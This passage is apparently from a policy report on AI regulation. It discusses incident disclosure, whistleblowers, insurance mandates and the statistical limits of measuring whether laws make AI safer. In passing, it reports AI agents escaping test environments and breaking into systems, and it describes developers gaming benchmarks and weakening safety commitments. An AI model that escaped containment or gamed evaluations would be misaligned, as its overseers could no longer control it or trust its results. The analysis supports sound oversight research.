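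Victims may want secrecy too. On 18 September the head of information security at Services Australia said he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without the agency's agreement. Secrecy can be sensible while a flaw can still be exploited, but the agency had already taken the portal offline. OpenAI had meanwhile promised to publish incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure, and within twelve if they needed a minor investigation. These deadlines are much shorter than the delay in the Medicare case, but OpenAI set them itself and decides when an incident is ready.

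### Employees and outside researchers

An engineer can notice an open connection months before investors learn of an attack. SB 53 requires developers to set up internal channels for reporting dangers and forbids them to retaliate, but it protects only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The law might not protect an engineer at Tolland who reported the misconfigured server if her job did not include that work.

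Employees can also act together. More than 1,000 people at leading AI companies have signed a letter calling for slower development, according to Mission Local. A developer that lost many of its engineers would struggle to replace them, so the threat of mass resignation could be stronger than a fine of $1 million. But employees who resign lose their access to information, and their shares may be worth more if they stay quiet.

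Outside researchers can understand a developer's records and don't depend on it for their careers, but they usually need its permission to see them. OpenAI let METR and Redwood investigate the attack on Hugging Face, but Mission Local reports that it restricted them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. They could explain what the agents did, but they could not establish whether OpenAI's managers had ignored warnings. An insurer would need to know that before covering the next accident.

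### Insurers as regulators

An insurer that agrees to pay for a developer's accidents has a financial reason to keep other people safe. Before it sells Tolland a policy, it can inspect the test network. It can charge less if the network is closed, make Tolland bear the first part of any loss, and refuse a claim if Tolland broke the policy's conditions. Insurers also sometimes fund safety research. American car insurers, for example, pay for an institute that crash-tests cars and publishes the results.

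Insurance can also create moral hazard, meaning that a firm becomes more careless because someone else will pay for its mistakes. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to limit risk more than offset this carelessness. Trout calls this a net regulatory effect. He finds the most potential for it in rare, very large accidents that harm outsiders, because customers already press developers to avoid many other kinds of accident.

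His case for insurance in AI rests mainly on problems that developers share, rather than on some firms being judgment-proof (unable to pay the damages they owe). A developer that invents a better safeguard pays for the research, but its competitors can copy the result. A disaster at one developer would also damage the others' reputations. An insurer that covered several developers could pay for research they all need and require the same precautions from each, so that none loses customers by being careful.

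#### What policies cover now

In late 2025, the market offered much less than this. Trout describes three kinds of policy that may pay for some harm from AI: technology errors and omissions, for faulty advice or code; general liability, for injury and property damage; and, more rarely, cyber insurance. Few such policies mention AI explicitly. Insurance brokers still expected existing policies to cover most losses so far, such as those from false answers or copyright violations. Courts also tend to favour the customer when a policy is ambiguous.

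Catastrophes are mostly uninsured. Policies almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and they cap the payment for any single claim. Insurers had also begun to exclude AI risks. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, was about to introduce exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Buyers may take an exclusion as a sign that insurers consider a risk serious, but an insurer that will not pay for an accident has no reason to inspect for its causes.

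#### A compulsory policy for catastrophes

Trout therefore proposes a law requiring frontier developers to buy insurance against catastrophic accidents. A single specialised insurer would cover the few major developers, ideally as a mutual owned jointly by those developers. If Tolland caused a $20 billion accident, its competitors would bear part of the cost, so they would have a reason to make Tolland close its network, as well as the knowledge to do it. The law would bar a developer from using an insurer it owned alone, because the developer would then be checking itself.

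The mutual would share some weaknesses with self-regulation. Its members might agree on weak rules that suit them all, or set rules that keep new competitors out. Each member would also have to let an organisation partly owned by its competitors inspect its most valuable secrets.

Critics of regulation by insurance, including the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, point out that insurers have often failed to control moral hazard or have charged too little in order to win customers. Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff have applied lessons from cybersecurity to AI. In earlier work with Daniel Woods, they found that lawyers for hacked companies often discourage investigators from writing down what went wrong, because victims could use a written report in court. Trout concedes that insurers have sometimes helped customers avoid liability in this way. An insurer can reduce successful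 claims by preventing accidents or by making them harder to prove, and the second method would undo some of what the disclosure laws are meant to achieve.

Insurers also struggle to price the risk of an AI catastrophe, because without past catastrophes to learn from, they can hardly tell whether a given precaution halves the risk or does nothing. They might still get useful information from near misses if developers had to report them.

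The limit of about $20 billion also means that the insurer loses the same amount in a $20 billion accident as in a $5 trillion one, so it has no financial reason to care about the difference. Trout replies that precautions against the smaller disaster should reduce the chance of the larger one too. This is plausible for an open test network, which could cause either, but less plausible for a danger that has no smaller version.

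Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would benefit from more demand for AI insurance, though he states that it did not fund the research. His argument relies mostly on economic theory and examples from other industries. He does not estimate how much harm an insurance mandate would prevent, or compare it in depth with licensing or supervision. A mandate would also depend heavily on government, because legislators would have to require developers to buy cover, decide which disasters it includes, and stop developers from meeting the requirement with policies that cover almost nothing.

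## Measuring whether regulation makes AI safer

The best studies of banks and factories drew on hundreds of failed banks or inspected workplaces. Only about ten companies develop frontier AI, and the break-ins of 2026 fell far short of the catastrophes that the new laws define. Regulators therefore have almost no cases from which to judge whether their rules prevent such catastrophes.

### What a few quiet years can show

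If five developers operate under a new law for four years without a catastrophe, that makes 20 firm-years. By the rule of three, the highest plausible yearly rate is then about 3 divided by 20, or 15% per firm. A higher rate would produce no catastrophes in 20 firm-years less than 5% of the time. But at 15% a year, the five developers would together have a better than even chance of causing at least one catastrophe each year. Four years without a catastrophe therefore cannot rule out an unacceptably high risk.

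It takes even more data to show that a law reduced the risk. Imagine that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 10% per firm without the law (p₁) and 5% with it (p₂). The number of firm-years needed in each group is roughly:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)² = 7.84 × 0.1375 ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 430

The 1.96 limits false alarms to the usual 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study 80% power, so it would detect a real difference of this size four times in five. With five firms in each group, the study would take 86 years. The table applies the same method to other rates, assuming incidents are independent random events.

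| What researchers count | Yearly rate per firm without the law | With the law | Firm-years needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very rare catastrophes | 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 |
| Catastrophes | 10% | 5% | 430 |
| Serious incidents | 2 | 1 | 24 |
| Minor incidents | 10 | 5 | 5 |

These figures assume that every firm in a group faces the same risk, that the risk stays constant and that one firm's accidents are unrelated to another's. None of these assumptions is realistic. Developers copy one another's methods and hire one another's staff, so a single flaw could affect several of them in the same month. If the results of five firms in the same year had a correlation of 0.25, they would provide as much information as two and a half independent firms. The 20 firm-years without an accident would then count as ten, and the highest plausible rate would be about 30%.

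Years without a catastrophe are still weak evidence about the level of risk. Under the original assumptions, 20 firm-years would pass without one 36% of the time if each firm's yearly risk was 5%, and 12% of the time if it was 10%. Someone who had thought the two risk levels equally likely should then consider the lower one about three times as likely as the higher, but would still not know whether the law had affected the risk.

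### Measures that stand in for catastrophes

Researchers will have to count smaller and more frequent events, such as those in the lower rows of the table. But each of these measures can change for reasons unrelated to safety.

Reported incidents may rise because reporting improved. A method ecologists use to estimate fish populations could help estimate the true number of incidents. If a developer reports 12 escapes by its agents, an outside team might search the logs separately and find 10, including 4 of the developer's 12. The team found a third of the escapes the developer knew about, so it probably found about a third of all escapes, which would total 30. The true number is higher if both mostly notice the same conspicuous cases.

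Near misses, such as an agent leaving its test environment without doing damage, are closer to the harm that regulators fear, but their number depends heavily on how many experiments a developer runs. With twice as many test runs, Anthropic might have had six break-ins instead of three without being any more careless, so researchers should compare rates per run. A falling rate is reassuring only about dangers that have the same causes as the near misses. Closing open internet connections would prevent many escapes, but it might do nothing to stop an employee from stealing a model's weights.

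Auditors can also count how many of last year's faults remain. A lower count could mean that the developer repaired the faults, that this year's auditor looked less carefully, or that the developer dropped the promise it had been breaking. The developer may also have repaired only the server named in the report and left the same fault on others.

A developer's average time to fix a flaw can get worse when it fixes an old one. If Tolland has fixed eight flaws in five days each and left two others open for months, its average is five days, because the open flaws do not count yet. When it fixes one of them after 210 days, the average rises to 28. The share of flaws still open 30 days after discovery is a better measure, although a developer that rarely looks for flaws can do well on that too.

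Security tests are useful because officials can repeat them, but developers can repeat them too. A model that passes a test 30% of the time has a 97% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts, so a published pass is weak evidence unless the developer also publishes the failures. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong et al., 2026) cites evidence that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on a public ranking before it released Llama 4. A more capable model may also fail an old test more often, even if its developer has become more careful.

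Companies have many other ways to look good under constant monitoring. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026) simulates companies that delay, lose data or choose convenient definitions. It proposes a minimum sample size and closer scrutiny of suspicious reports, but does not estimate how common these tactics are.

### What studies of developers have measured

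Several recent studies compare what AI companies promise with what they publish. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies that had made safety commitments in 2023 and 2024. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

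A zero means only that the researchers found too little public evidence, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. A high score does not show that the commitments changed anything, because the company might have done the same without them. Wang and colleagues want future commitments to require reports that would help show whether the commitments made a difference.

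Studies of safety frameworks have the same limitation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 developers' frameworks against 65 criteria but could not determine from the documents whether the developers followed them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues for outside reviews partly because it is so often unclear whether developers follow their frameworks. Two developers, Anthropic and G42, had already promised to commission such reviews.

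*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of developers' frameworks to track how their promises changed. For 64% of the important changes, the developer's account of the revision did not clearly identify what had changed. The figure falls to 30% if a vague mention of the right subject counts as disclosure. Of the changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened or removed them, and developers were less likely to disclose these changes than ones that strengthened a commitment.

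A language model did the first round of coding, and only Zhu checked it by hand, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Some of the weakened promises may also have been pointless. Still, a developer that keeps eight of its ten promises can raise its compliance score from 80% to 100% by deleting the other two. Researchers should therefore judge a developer by the framework that was in force when the study began. They should also save a copy of it, because Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced with changed text under the same web address or version label.

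New laws can also produce paperwork before they change anything else. About a month after the EU's transparency duties began, *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) found 1,394 description pages on Hugging Face that named the AI Act. Of these, 1,128 briefly stated who was responsible for complying, not how they complied. The study covered only English pages, and publishers can comply without mentioning the Act.

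None of these studies measured how developers behaved before and after a law or an outside test, so they cannot show whether either made developers more careful.

### Simulations of oversight

Researchers can also study regulation by simulating an industry and changing its rules. This shows what could happen under the model's assumptions, which researchers must compare with the real world.

*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models private regulators that a government licenses to check AI companies. Each regulator decides whether to pay for good tests, and the companies see its choice before they decide how careful to be. The government could pay a bounty for every unsafe company a regulator catches, but this fails because a regulator earns no bounty if its tests make every company behave. If those tests cost $1 million, the regulator ends up $1 million worse off than one without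 good tests, which also catches nobody.

Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless they miss something they should have caught. With a payment of $2 million, the good regulator now earns $1 million after costs, while a careless one risks losing the payment. The scheme works only if the government can discover what regulators missed, so it would need something like the backchecks in Gujarat. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), a similar model that includes users, also found that a good outcome is impossible if nobody can tell careful regulators from those that cut corners.

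*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) uses an economic model to study a company that builds a general AI system and other companies that adapt it for particular uses. In this model, a weak safety standard that applies only to the adapting companies can make the final product less safe than no standard at all. The first company knows that the others must meet the standard, so it spends less on safety.

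Clear rules can also have side effects. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (Xufeng He, 2026) simulates 80 firms that learn by trial and error how close to a legal limit they can profitably operate. Replacing a vague rule with a precise, machine-readable one increased the share of firms just inside the limit from 37% to 41%, and harm to consumers rose by about 15%. Partly randomising audits and letting officials intervene when they saw signs of harm brought harm almost back to its original level, without more audits. Removing the randomisation made little difference, so most of the improvement came from checking for harm.

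This model uses invented payoffs, and its firms are not AI developers. It also assumes that officials can observe harm reasonably well, but they could not observe the harm from a catastrophe that has never happened.

#### An artificial market for AI models

The simulation by Dave and colleagues is much more detailed. Six AI developers compete for 51 groups of customers over 40 simulated months. The simulation also includes a regulator, investors, a news outlet and an organisation that publishes benchmark scores. Strategic decisions come from language models in some runs and from fixed rules in others.

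The main experiment tested whether benchmarks become more accurate when the evaluator keeps the questions and scoring weights secret. Accuracy means how closely a benchmark's score matches the satisfaction of the customers the benchmark is most relevant to. When all benchmarks went from public to secret, the gap between score and satisfaction shrank on ten of the 13 and widened on the other three.

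One of the three was a medical benchmark that mainly rewards knowledge. Its secret version gave more credit for reasoning, which the simulated developers were better at, so their scores rose even though the models had become no more useful to doctors. Keeping a test secret may therefore stop developers from preparing for it and still leave it measuring the wrong thing.

This result depends heavily on values the researchers set by hand, especially how much each benchmark rewards each skill. When they started the fixed-rule runs with a different set of benchmarks, the medical gap no longer widened. If only customers with strong safety needs counted, four of the 13 results would reverse.

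Dave and colleagues also let the evaluator sell developers extra test attempts and early access. In the two runs with language models, the gap between scores and satisfaction widened slightly and the market became less concentrated. In the runs with fixed rules, the market became more concentrated, though that could be chance. Two runs are far too few to settle whether paying an evaluator corrupts it.

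The simulation does not test whether audits make AI safer. When its regulator orders an audit, the program cuts the developer's research efficiency by 15% for three months, which is an assumption rather than a finding. Dave and colleagues describe how someone could use the model to study audits of safety promises, but they have not run that experiment.

### Comparisons that regulators could arrange

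State laws often make good natural experiments. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) compares candidates in states that had regulated AI-generated material with earlier candidates in those states, and with candidates in other states in the same year, to see whether they used less of it. The comparison is possible because each candidate runs in one state. It would hardly work for frontier AI, because the same few developers are subject to the laws of California, New York and Illinois and also serve the states without such laws.

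Other standard methods have similar problems. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests measuring the effect of an Indian data law by comparing Indian firms with foreign ones, or firms just above a legal threshold with firms just below it. Very few AI developers are close to the revenue threshold in the state laws, and a developer near it could delay a large training run to avoid the rules. The book also warns that the Indian law is taking effect while AI is spreading through the firms it covers. A good comparison group would therefore use AI but not be covered by the law, and such a group hardly exists for frontier AI.

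Regulators can still create useful comparisons. If ten audits each contain 50 verifiable facts, a second team could recheck 100 of the 500 at random. If it found no errors, probably no more than about 3% of the facts would be wrong. Errors may cluster in one auditor's reports, so the team should recheck some facts from every auditor. Rechecking measures whether audits are accurate, which is easier to establish than whether they prevent harm. Brundage and colleagues want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund independent studies of audit quality and publish the results.

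Assigning auditors to developers by lottery each year would show which auditors are unusually lenient. If one auditor reported half as many faults as the others did at several developers, the auditor would probably be the reason. A lottery could also decide which developers get resident evaluators first. There are 252 ways to choose five developers out of ten, so luck would be an unlikely explanation if the five chosen all had fewer faults afterwards than the other five. With only five developers, there are ten ways to choose two, so the two chosen would have the fewest faults by chance one time in ten.

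Choosing test networks for inspection at random would provide many more cases. Officials could inspect 100 of Tolland's 400 networks and check all 400 for open connections three months later. Engineers might apply what they learned to the other 300, which would improve safety but make the inspections look less effective than they were.

Researchers can also compare developers before and after a law takes effect. This will be difficult for the EU's powers, which began in August 2026, because the attack on Hugging Face and the American restrictions on Fable in the previous two months had given developers other reasons to change. Developers may also prepare for a law long before it starts, and their models change all the time.

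The Illinois audits are a better opportunity because they do not begin until January 2028. Outside researchers could search a random sample of each developer's 2027 logs for escapes and open connections, then repeat the search with the same method a year later. If the practices that auditors check improved suddenly while other practices at the same companies did not, the audits would be a likely cause. If everything improved gradually, better engineering would be the more likely cause. Before the audits begin, regulators would have to ask developers to keep their 2027 logs.
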